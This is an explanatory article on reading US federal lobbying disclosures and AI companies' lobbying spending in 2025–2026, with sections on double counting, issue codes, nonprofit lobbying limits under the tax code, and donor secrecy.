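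A reader can't subtract the $700,000 using the LD-2, because the form doesn't break down the total. A charity's Form 990 may list direct and grassroots lobbying separately, but it covers a whole year and comes out much later. Totals are comparable only between filers that ticked the same box. A Method A total is the better guide to federal lobbying. A Method B or C total is closer to what an organisation spends on influencing legislation of every kind, provided the organisation did little work on agency rules.

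Anthropic used Method A for the first quarter of 2026. Its total of $1,560,000 therefore excludes any state lobbying and any advertisements it bought to urge the public to pressure Congress.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Anthropic's total, which Axios rounded to $1.6 million, already includes payments to its outside firms. Those firms also file their own reports with Anthropic as the client, and Oprysko reported that Anthropic paid them $490,000 that quarter. Searching the register for the company's name returns both sets of reports, and adding them together counts the fees twice, giving $2.05 million, about 31 percent too much. Roughly $1.07 million went to staff, overhead, dues and other costs, and the rest to the firms. OpenAI's total of $1 million for the quarter likewise includes $330,000 in outside fees.

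The Clerk and Secretary note that an organisation's expenses should exceed the fees reported by any lobbying firms it hires. As a rough check, if the firms' fees for a quarter add up to more than the organisation's own total, somebody has probably made a mistake, though rounding can produce small differences.

Fees can appear more than twice when one firm hires another. Suppose a nonprofit with its own lobbyists pays a firm $50,000, and the firm pays $20,000 of that to a second firm. The nonprofit includes $50,000 in its expenses, the first firm reports $50,000 because it must report its gross income, and the second firm reports $20,000. The fees add up to $120,000 across the three reports, but the nonprofit paid $50,000.

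Trade association dues create a similar problem, because a company's total should include the lobbying share of its dues, and the association reports the same money when it spends it on lobbying. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers first-quarter reports from 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations. Any single total for such a group will count dues twice unless the compiler subtracts them, and the reports don't give the amount to subtract. The overlap may be small for a company that spends millions on its own lobbying, but it could be most of the total for a company that lobbies almost entirely through associations.

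Amended reports can also lead to double counting. Legilist, a website that lists lobbying filings, shows two reports from Anthropic for the second quarter of 2025, an original for $910,000 and an amended version for $920,000 that replaces it. Adding every Anthropic report listed for 2025 would give $4.04 million, but the correct total is $3.13 million.

Published figures for the same company sometimes disagree. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) gave Anthropic's spending as $1.18 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.1 million in the fourth. Anthropic's own reports for those quarters listed $1,010,000 and $840,000. Counting outside firms' fees twice could explain the higher figures, and the gap grew in the fourth quarter, when, by Oprysko's account, Anthropic was hiring more firms. But other mistakes could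 have the same effect.

### A published total that doesn't match the filings

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. The article is based on a review of new disclosures and was published by POGO Investigates, the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

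Dividing $7.5 million by 1.23 gives about $6.1 million for the second quarter. (An earlier version of POGO's article had 22 percent instead of 23, which barely changes the result.) But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), the companies' own totals for that quarter were $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, which add up to $4.42 million. POGO's implied figure is about $1.7 million, or 38 percent, higher.

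The third quarter has a similar gap. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (24 Orë, 2026), an Albanian news report based on official declarations, puts the same three companies' combined spending at nearly $6 million. If that is right, their spending rose by roughly a third from the second quarter, and POGO's total is too high and its growth rate too low.

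Outside fees, the obvious explanation for the $1.7 million gap in the second quarter, may be too small to account for it. In the first quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI paid outside firms a combined $820,000. Oprysko doesn't give a figure for Nvidia, but it can't have paid more than the $610,000 spent by Coretsu, a start-up that came second to Microsoft in the ranking. The three companies' fees therefore came to at most $1.43 million. But the ranking covers only AI-related lobbying, and the fees may have risen by the second quarter, so this comparison doesn't rule out double counting.

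The published totals show that POGO's number is not a simple sum of what the three companies reported for themselves. Without POGO's calculation, any explanation of the difference would be a guess. The totals on each company's own LD-2s are safer for comparing companies, and for these three they still show a sharp rise during 2026.

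## What the filings show about AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic report spending much less on federal lobbying than the largest technology companies, but their spending has grown far faster than federal lobbying as a whole. OpenAI spent $2.99 million in 2025, 70 percent more than in 2024. Anthropic spent $3.13 million, more than four times its 2024 total. According to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, all reported federal lobbying rose 15.9 percent in 2025, to $5.33 billion. The two companies together made up about 0.1 percent of that total.

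### Spending by quarter

The table gives each company's own LD-2 totals in millions of dollars.

| Company | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.20 | – |
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.97 | – |
| Nvidia | – | 0.62 | 1.9 | – | – | 1.25 | – |
| Meta | ~8.0 | – | 5.8 | – | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
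| Alphabet, all subsidiaries | ~3.7 | – | – | – | 4.13 | 5.3 | – |
| Google only | – | – | 3.6 | – | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | 2.0 | – | ~2.3 | 2.69 | – |
| Amazon | – | – | 4.4 | – | 4.4 | – | – |

Anthropic's figures come from its filings, and OpenAI's for 2025 come from Ithildin, an unofficial online compilation. Most of the others come from journalists' counts, including *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) and, for Meta's latest quarter, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). A dash marks a quarter that these counts leave out, and the company's own LD-2 for that quarter has the figure. A tilde marks an estimate calculated from other published figures. For example, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, about $900,000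 less than a year earlier, which puts its spending in the first quarter of 2025 at about $8 million.

POGO reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined total of about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. That would put their total for the third quarter of 2025 at about $4.7 million, but their figures in the table add up to $3.83 million. The table omits POGO's totals because they seem to run higher than the companies' own LD-2 reports, as they did for the second quarter.

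Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the visible growth in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Nvidia's trend is less clear because it tripled its spending in a single quarter of 2025, then reported a third less by the second quarter of 2026.

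Meta spent the most in the two first quarters in the table. Trade association dues paid in January could explain this, though the filings aren't enough to confirm it.

Alphabet has two rows because it files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube. Axios reported $3.57 million for Google in the second quarter of 2026, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives a figure of $5.3 million for Alphabet. The subsidiaries probably explain most of the gap. Anyone who searches the register only for the best-known name will undercount the spending of a company that files this way.

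### Why Meta's or Microsoft's total isn't its AI spending

An LD-2 report gives one dollar figure for everything the filer lobbied on. Nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic lobby on concerns AI, so their totals are close to what they spend on AI lobbying. Meta's and Microsoft's totals include many other issues. Meta's lobbyists worked on data privacy, encryption and cross-border data flows as well as AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios, and Microsoft's lobbyists worked on tax, digital trade and software patents. Both companies also lobbied on children's online safety, a debate only partly about AI chatbots.

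Amazon's report for the last quarter of 2025, filed on the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form*, is 24 pages long, while OpenAI's for that quarter is five. For a single issue area, Amazon's report lists 14 lobbyists and contacts with government bodies including the Treasury, the State Department, the U.S. Trade Representative and the National Security Council.

Nobody outside these companies can tell how much of a reported lobbying total went to AI. Counting the issue areas that mention AI doesn't reveal the share, because one area might have taken up a single meeting and another most of the quarter. A company's total is therefore an upper limit on what it spent lobbying on AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta reported $5.99 million, about three times Anthropic's $1.97 million. Meta spent more on AI policy than Anthropic's entire total only if AI took up more than about a third of Meta's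 lobbying. It may well have, but the filings don't show the share.

Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders. This figure is closer to a measure of AI lobbying than the companies' total lobbying spending is, but it covers only outside firms' income and so leaves out the companies' own staff. It can also include some non-AI work, because a firm reports one sum per client even if it lobbied for that client on both AI and tax.

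### How many lobbyists the companies name

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 and 324 in the second, according to Issue One. The count includes both staff and people at outside firms, whatever subject they lobbied on. Public Citizen instead flags reports from any client that mention AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. Of the lobbyists Issue One counted, 30 in the first quarter and 31 in the second worked for firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

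Alphabet went from 88 lobbyists to 111 between the two quarters, and Meta stayed at 86. Alphabet's increase of 23 is larger than the six companies' combined increase, so the other four either cut back slightly or shared more of their lobbyists.

Issue One doesn't divide the 324 into staff and outside lobbyists, but a reader can do this for each company by searching the register for it first as registrant and then as client. Anthropic had seven in-house lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, up from five at the end of 2025. OpenAI had four at the end of 2025. Including outside firms, OpenAI had 18 lobbyists in 2024, up from three in 2023, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics.

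Four outside firms reported fees from OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Miller Strategies received $150,000, Akin Gump $80,000, and DLA Piper and Mercury Public Affairs $50,000 each. Together, the fees come to about a third of OpenAI's own total. Anthropic spent about the same share on outside firms that quarter.

Some lobbying firms sell access to one party. Anthropic has paid Acquia Group and Continental Strategy, which have Republican founders, a total of nearly $1 million since 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. It has also hired Tower 19 and Avenue Solutions, which have ties to Democrats.

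All seven of Anthropic's in-house lobbyists have held government posts, according to job histories on Legilist, and so had Rachel Appleton, the company's first in-house lobbyist. OpenAI's four-person team also included people who had worked in Congress, according to the website Legis1. These two teams are too small to represent all 324 lobbyists. Finding the share for the rest would require checking each lobbyist's first filing for each client, and the result would still be a minimum because GAO found that filings often omit such posts.

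The term "former official" also covers very different careers. Anthropic listed three new lobbyists in its report for the first quarter of 2026. Justin Maturo had been deputy chief of staff to a member of Congress until that January. Benjamin Merkel worked for Senator Patty Murray for about 12 years before his year at the White House. Anthony Cimino left the staff of a House committee in 2012, so his congressional contacts are probably much less useful than Maturo's.

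### Two reports, line by line

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* for the last quarter of 2025 names no bills and lists three issue codes: CPI (computer industry), CPT (copyright, patents and trademarks) and SCI (science and technology). The CPI topics are artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright. The SCI topics are the same, except that privacy replaces copyright.

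The other lines are more useful. Two of the four lobbyists, Meghan Dorn and Matt Rimkunas, worked on the copyright entry, and they contacted only Congress. All four worked on the other two entries, which list the White House as well as Congress. The SCI entry also lists the Commerce and Labor Departments. OpenAI therefore contacted someone senior at the Labor Department, but none of the listed topics concerns jobs or workers, so readers can't tell what they discussed.

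Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 has seven codes and far more detail.

| Issue code | Subjects | Bodies contacted | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI and SCI | The same list under both: nine broad topics, a chip export rule, and 15 bills and budget items | House, Senate, White House, Commerce, Treasury | 7 |
| DEF, defence | A shorter version of that list, without child safety, health or jobs | The same five | 7 |
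| HCR, health | AI in health care | House, Senate | 3 |
| CSP, consumer safety | The KIDS Act and GUARD Act | House, Senate | 2 |
| ENG, energy | Energy infrastructure for AI | House, Senate | 3 |
| LBR, labour | AI and the workforce, with three bills on jobs | House, Senate, White House | 5 |

The filing doesn't reliably show who lobbied whom on which bill. Leah Graham and Anthony Cimino seem to have handled the two child safety bills, and only in Congress, but both bills also appear in the long CPI and SCI lists, next to seven lobbyists and five government bodies. Anthropic could have discussed the GUARD Act with the White House, and the form would look the same. The health and energy entries have the same problem.

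Anthropic's first-quarter report had only three issue codes and listed the House, the Senate and the White House. By the second quarter the company had added the Commerce and Treasury Departments, two bills on military AI and two on chip exports. Axios reported that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic in June, which took its models offline and led to hurried negotiations. That would explain the contacts with Commerce. But the form lists only "Matters related to Export Controls and Distillation" (distillation means training one model on the outputs of another). Those words would cover a request to tighten limits on Nvidia's chip sales, to lift the limits on Anthropic's own models, or both.

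Neither form has a line for whether the company supported or opposed anything. For most of the bills it listed, Anthropic wrote "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which narrows down a huge defence bill a little but adds nothing for a bill entirely about AI. A box for "support" or "oppose" might not help much, since companies often try to amend a bill rather than pass or defeat it. Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on the industry, says that Meta tried to add legal immunity for technology companies to the Kids Online Safety Act. A company could report such work on an LD-2 by giving only the bill's name.

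### What the companies want

POGO reports that AI companies' positions on regulation vary and that some want more oversight, and the companies' public positions support this. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, however, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The clearest federal example is the 2025 fight over a provision that would in effect have barred states from regulating AI. OpenAI and Google pushed for it, arguing that differing state laws would create legal uncertainty and hold back innovation, according to the Washington Examiner. Meta also opposed state regulation, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic opposed the provision, arguing that the country couldn't wait for Congress to act. The Senate dropped it from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act that July.

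Munis reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed different Illinois bills on catastrophic harm in spring 2026. OpenAI's preferred bill would shield frontier developers from liability if their AI caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported SB3261, which would require developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Munis calls the bills opposing, though the legislature could in principle pass both. This activity does not appear in the federal lobbying register because these are state bills.

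Nvidia has a different priority and a clear interest in looser export rules. For years the US government has stopped it from selling its most advanced chips to China, which has cost the company an estimated $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia raised its lobbying spending from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025, and its reports covered export control reform.

A company's motives are harder to judge when it asks for more regulation. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wanted rules that would favour its own business. SB3261 would bind Anthropic too, so the company would gain only if its rivals found the rules more costly to follow, or if customers came to trust it more. The Illinois liability bill, which OpenAI supports, raises a similar question because it would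 protect every frontier developer, including Anthropic. A company's position on a bill is good evidence of what it wants from lawmakers, but a lobbying report doesn't contain enough evidence to show why it wants it.

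## Tax rules for nonprofits: lobbying limits and donor secrecy

A company's lobbying report names the business that pays for the lobbying, but a nonprofit's report usually names only the nonprofit, because US tax law lets most nonprofits keep their donors' names private. Tax law also sets how much a nonprofit may lobby and whether it may take part in elections.

### What each kind of organisation may do

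A company can lobby as much as it likes, but section 162(e) of the tax code stops it from deducting the cost as a business expense. At the 21 percent corporate rate, a profitable company saves $210,000 in tax when it spends $1 million on advertising a product, but saves no tax when it spends that amount on lobbying Congress.

The limits nonprofits face depend on their tax category. The table follows *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025), which Chung, a legislative attorney, wrote for Congress.

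| Category | Lobbying on legislation | Election work | Can payers deduct the money? | Are donors' names public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited | None | Yes | No |
| Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Taxed from the first dollar | None | Yes | Yes |
| Social welfare organisation, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if it serves the organisation's purpose | Some, if it isn't the primary activity | Generally not | No |
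| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | Unlimited, if it serves the association's purpose | Some, if it isn't the primary activity | Business members can, except for the share that pays for lobbying or politics | No |

Public charities raise money from many sources. A private foundation has only a few, often a single family or company, and the law treats it more strictly. It generally owes a 20 percent tax on anything it spends on lobbying, and a further 100 percent if it doesn't correct the spending in time.

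Social welfare organisations can lobby much more freely. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, lets them lobby as their main activity if the legislation bears on their programmes, but their purpose must be the good of the community as a whole. In one IRS example, a group that represents the tenants of a single apartment complex doesn't qualify, but a group that promotes the legal rights of all tenants in a community may. By the same logic, a group that worked mainly for one AI company's benefit shouldn't qualify, though it could argue that the policy the company wanted was also good for the public. Social welfare status is weak evidence that a group meets this test, because a new group only has to notify the IRS that it intends to operate as a social welfare organisation.

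No regulation defines how much election work is too much. Some groups take "not the primary activity" to mean that they can spend up to 49 percent of their money on campaigns. Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* calls this reading aggressive. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but dropped them after a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred the agency from spending money on new rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied a test that sounds stricter, forbidding any "substantial" purpose outside social welfare. Chung notes that courts have rarely found a practical difference between the two tests.

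A trade association can be tax-exempt even if all it does is lobby for its members' business interests. It must either tell members what share of their dues went to lobbying or politics, which they can't deduct, or pay a tax on that spending itself.

### How much a charity may lobby

For charities, lobbying means trying to influence legislation at any level of government, including ballot measures and Senate votes on nominees. As with Method B, pressing an agency about a rule doesn't count. Nonpartisan research, testimony a legislature officially requests, and discussion of broad social issues generally don't count either. A charity can therefore do a good deal of policy work without using any of its lobbying allowance.

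Most charities can elect to have the IRS measure their lobbying by a formula, under section 501(h) of the tax code. They do so by filing a short form, Form 5768. The formula starts from a charity's "exempt purpose" spending, which is everything it spends in a year except the cost of managing investments, unrelated business and some fundraising, according to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*. For a charity that spends $2 million, it works like this:

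| Part of the budget | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| **Total** | | **$250,000** |

A charity may spend up to a quarter of the $250,000, or $62,500, on grassroots lobbying. If it spends nothing on grassroots lobbying, it can spend the full $250,000 on direct lobbying.

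The allowance can't exceed $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. A charity that spends $100 million a year gets the same allowance, which is 1 percent of its spending. Anthropic reported spending more than $1 million on federal lobbying in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess. If the $2 million charity spent $300,000 on lobbying in a year, it would owe $12,500. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying normally exceeded 150 percent of the limit, or $375,000 a year, which the IRS generally judges over four years. The charity could therefore overspend while a major bill was before Congress without losing its exemption.

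Electing can also affect whether a charity has to register its lobbyists. According to the Alliance for Justice's factsheet *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds*, an electing charity may use the tax definitions to work out whether it has reached the LDA's thresholds for time and money. Most contacts with agencies then don't count. A charity that works mainly on agency rules could therefore stay off the register, while a company doing identical work might have to sign up.

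Fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had elected the formula, according to a 2012 law review article that Chung cites. The rest must keep lobbying to "no substantial part" of what they do, a test with no fixed limit. Courts look at how much time a charity spends on lobbying, how continuously it lobbies and how important lobbying is to its purpose. They have accepted lobbying that took up between 5 and 20 percent of a charity's spending, but they don't decide on the percentage alone.

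For the $2 million charity, 5 to 20 percent would be $100,000 to $400,000. The formula's $250,000 limit falls in the middle and is certain. For a charity that spends $100 million, even 5 percent would be $5 million, five times the formula's $1 million cap. A very large charity that wants to lobby a lot may therefore prefer the vaguer test, but it is riskier. If the IRS finds the lobbying substantial, the charity can lose its exemption and owe a 5 percent tax on its lobbying spending.

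### One campaign, two organisations

Paired organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, usually divide the work. The charity does research and public education, funded by tax-deductible donations, and the social welfare organisation does most of the lobbying and any election work.

In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), a group that planned to lobby heavily argued that the IRS had violated its freedom of speech by refusing it charity status. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress had only declined to subsidise the group's lobbying through deductible gifts and had not stopped it from speaking. The Court noted that the group could lobby as a social welfare organisation and set up a separate charity for its other work.

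Campaigners have a good reason to set up both a charity and a social welfare organisation early. A charity that loses its status for lobbying too much or taking part in an election can't then become a social welfare organisation, unless it is a church or a related body.

A charity can pay its sister organisation for charitable work such as research. But the IRS may count a gift or a cheap loan to an organisation that lobbies as lobbying by the charity itself, so a careful charity restricts the grant in writing to other work. None of the charity's money can go towards elections. Transfers from the sister organisation to the charity are much less of a concern, because the lobbying limits apply to what a charity spends, not to where its income comes from.

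Suppose a charity and its affiliated social welfare organisation want Congress to pass a bill on AI testing. The charity publishes a study of testing failures. The social welfare organisation takes the study to Senate offices, runs advertisements for the bill and later endorses candidates who voted for it. The lobbying register may show only the social welfare organisation, although tax-deductible gifts to the charity paid for the research. Anyone trying to find out what the campaign cost has to look up both organisations.

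The IRS tolerates fairly close public ties between a charity and a related social welfare organisation. In 2008 it told its staff not to pursue cases in which the charity's website linked to the related organisation's home page.

### What Form 990 shows, and how late

Form 990 has much more information about an organisation than a lobbying report does, including its revenue, spending, assets, grants, and the names and pay of its directors and officers. An organisation that controls others must also report the money it transfers to them, according to the IRS's *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020). Groups with annual receipts of $50,000 or less generally file only a brief electronic notice, so a small new campaign may leave almost no financial record.

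Charities must report their lobbying on Schedule C, the part of Form 990 that covers politics, and the details depend on whether they elected the 501(h) formula. Social welfare organisations and trade associations report lobbying mainly to show how much of their members' dues is deductible, so the schedule is a weaker guide to how much they lobby.

The return can be very useful on elections, though. A social welfare organisation must name each political organisation it paid, including super PACs, and give the amount. It must also say whether the money came from its own funds or from contributions it passed straight on. A group that exists mostly to move donors' money to a super PAC should therefore be identifiable from its return, even though the return doesn't name the donors.

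The main drawback is the delay. If a nonprofit that uses the calendar year for its accounts spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, its return would be due on 15 May 2027, or in November 2027 with an automatic extension. Before 2020, the IRS took another 14 to 18 months to publish returns, according to the Johnson Center, which studies philanthropy. At that pace, the return would come out between July 2028 and May 2029. Lobbying reports come out much sooner.

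The wait was sometimes longer after 2020, but the IRS has since cleared a backlog of several years. As a result, ProPublica's free database gained more than 900,000 recent returns, according to *Nonprofit Explorer Adds a Million New Form 990s*. Readers who need a return sooner can also ask the nonprofit, which must provide it or face a penalty of $20 a day, up to $10,000.

Form 990 may change. In April 2026 the Treasury announced plans to collect more information on government grants and contracts and on fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit takes in and manages money for a project that has no tax exemption of its own. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), the government expects to publish proposed regulations and take public comments before it finalises anything. Better reporting on fiscal sponsorship would help people researching AI policy campaigns, since a sponsored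 project has no Form 990 of its own.

### Who can see the donors' names

Nonprofits list their large donors on Schedule B of Form 990. The usual threshold is $5,000 in a year, but a charity with broad public support lists only donors who also gave more than 2 percent of its total contributions. In an example from the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity that raised $700,000 can leave out someone who gave $11,000, because that is less than 2 percent of its contributions ($14,000).

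A charity gives these donors' names to the IRS, but neither the charity nor the IRS has to make them public. A social welfare organisation or trade association writes "N/A" on the IRS form instead of each name and keeps the details in its own records in case the agency asks.

The public copy includes the amount of each listed gift, unless the amount would identify the donor. A reader might learn that one person or company supplied 80 percent of a group's income without learning who it was. This matters when judging control, because a group has more reason to listen to a dominant funder than to one funder among fifty.

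According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, the rule that keeps donors' names private covers annual returns but not applications for tax exemption. If a new nonprofit named its first backers in its application, anyone can see them.

Social welfare organisations and trade associations had to give the IRS their large donors' names until 2018, when the agency dropped the requirement. A federal court in Montana overturned that decision because the IRS hadn't asked for public comment first. The IRS then asked for comments, received 8,387 and adopted the change again in May 2020. The change affected what the government held on file but not what the public could see, because the law already kept those names confidential.

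Opponents of the change said it would let more anonymous money, some of it foreign, into elections. The IRS replied that Congress hadn't given it the job of enforcing campaign finance law, and that it could rarely share donors' names with the agencies that enforce it. Attorneys general from 19 states and the District of Columbia objected to losing access to the donor lists, while 11 others said they didn't rely on them.

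In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court made donor disclosure harder to require. California had demanded that charities give its attorney general their full Schedule B, including donors' names. Two charities refused and sued, one of them the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the charitable sister of the group behind the AI preemption letter. The Court ruled 6–3 for the charities. The majority found a "dramatic mismatch" between California's aim of catching fraud and its demand for every charity's donor list, since the state rarely used the lists to start investigations. California's offer to keep the names confidential did not save the rule.

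The decision struck down one state's rule. The IRS can still collect charities' donor lists, and the FEC can still publish the names of people who give to super PACs. But the decision set a tougher test, under which a disclosure rule that burdens freedom of association must be "narrowly tailored" to an important government interest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021), courts might now apply that test to campaign finance disclosure too.

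The National Taxpayers Union Foundation sued in July 2026 to stop the IRS from collecting charities' donor lists, according to *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists* (Cohn, 2026). If the foundation wins, the IRS would no longer routinely receive these lists, but the public would see no difference.

### The argument over secrecy

The case for donor privacy is that people can be harmed when their names become public. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Supporters of the 2020 rule change argued that donors faced similar risks and that governments can't always keep their names confidential. The California attorney general's office had mistakenly put thousands of charities' donor lists online, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme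 Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) notes, and the IRS admitted to accidental disclosures of its own.

Opponents of donor secrecy argue that people can't judge a message properly if they don't know who paid for it. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning for election money in 1976, when it upheld the disclosure of campaign donors in *Buckley v. Valeo*. Donors can avoid that disclosure by giving through a nonprofit. At the end of the 2026 midterm campaign, a group of Democratic super PACs received at least $26 million from a nonprofit formed only weeks before, according to Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. The super PACs named the nonprofit as their donor, which left the nonprofit's own donors undisclosed. Republicans benefit from the same rules. Freedom 250, a group linked to President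 Trump, doesn't have to disclose the source of the tens of millions of dollars it spent on celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary, according to CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money* (2026).

Secrecy is easiest to justify for an individual who gives to an unpopular cause and may face real danger. A company that funds a campaign on a bill affecting its own sales mostly risks bad publicity, and the public has more reason to want its name. The current rules protect both equally. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court suggested exempting minor parties that could show a real risk of harassment, and a disclosure law could do the same for nonprofits. Chung thinks Congress would probably have more room to require disclosure than California did, because it could make disclosure a condition of tax exemption. New York already makes some organisations that lobby the state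 name their funders.

For now, nearly every nonprofit on either side of the AI debate may keep its donors private, so a missing donor list is no sign that a group has something unusual to hide. A group that publishes its list voluntarily discloses more than the law requires.

### Tracing money from the giver's side

Private foundations are the main exception to donor secrecy. Their annual return, Form 990-PF, is public, names their contributors, and must list the grants they make. A reader who can't find a nonprofit's donors in its return can search foundations' returns for the nonprofit's name. Foundations must also supply their last three years of returns on request, with all schedules, according to the Council on Foundations' *Public Disclosure of Form 990-PF*.

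Comparing the two kinds of return can help identify an unnamed donor. If a nonprofit's Schedule B shows an unnamed gift of $1.2 million, and a foundation's return for the same period lists a $1.2 million grant to that nonprofit, the foundation is probably the donor. The same comparison can be made with other nonprofits that make grants, since they report them on Form 990.

Some donations are harder to trace. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the account holder recommends grants. The charity reports only the combined total for these accounts, so a reader may find a grant but not who recommended it. Companies and individuals who give directly don't file any public return that lists their gifts. Companies may also give through corporate foundations, but some of these are legally public charities and can omit donors' names from the public copies of their tax returns.

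Because of these gaps, a search may reveal one group's funders and miss another's, even if both groups disclose equally little about their donors. Foundation grants will turn up, but direct donations from a company or a rich individual won't. An empty search therefore doesn't show that a group has no large donors, and it isn't evidence that a company funds it.

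## The advocacy nonprofits that campaign on AI: size, lobbyists and funders

A nonprofit can keep its donors' names private, but once it lobbies enough to register, its lobbyists' names are public, so anyone can compare their number with the companies'. Public Citizen counted AI lobbyists in February 2026 and found that businesses and their trade groups accounted for about four-fifths of federal lobbying on AI. Nonprofits that exist to campaign on AI made up only a small part of the rest.

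### Counting the lobbyists

Public Citizen searched House lobbying filings from 2020 to 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as facial recognition. It found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, reported work on these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022.

Many lobbyists have several clients, so Public Citizen also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Someone who worked on AI for five clients in 2025 counts once in the first total and five times in the second. Companies and their trade groups had 5,016 of that year's 6,110 pairings (82 percent), and all other clients had 1,094 (18 percent).

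The 18 percent includes unions and universities as well as advocacy groups of every kind. A university that wants federal money for computing counts toward it, and so does a group that wants safety rules for AI developers. Public Citizen doesn't publish a separate figure for groups that work mainly on AI.

The 82 percent covers an equally mixed group. Public Citizen's table of the clients with the most AI lobbyists includes Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, many of whose members are nonprofit hospitals. Some businesses want more AI regulation, as the record labels do on copyright, so the figure isn't the share of lobbyists who oppose regulation. It doesn't measure spending either, because two lobbyists at a nonprofit with a tiny budget count as much as two of Microsoft's 63.

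Public Citizen acknowledges that searching for phrases misses some lobbying. For example, a company that wrote "energy infrastructure" on its form may have been lobbying about data centres. The register also leaves out the talks in which companies help set the rules of regional electricity markets, where a former federal energy regulator's consulting firm represents a data centre trade group. Both examples involve businesses, so a fuller count would probably raise the corporate share a little. But the method also overstates how much lobbying is about AI, because it counts a lobbyist who worked on AI for one afternoon the same as one who worked on nothing else all year.

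OpenSecrets counted 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025, in an analysis that also ran as Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, while Public Citizen counted 1,024. Public Citizen's wider search terms explain part of the gap. About 10 percent of its lobbyists matched only on terms other than AI, and if the same was true of clients, removing them would leave about 920. The remaining gap of about 150 could come from how the two organisations matched names or when they downloaded the data. Public Citizen also merged some subsidiaries with their parent companies, but that would lower its count.

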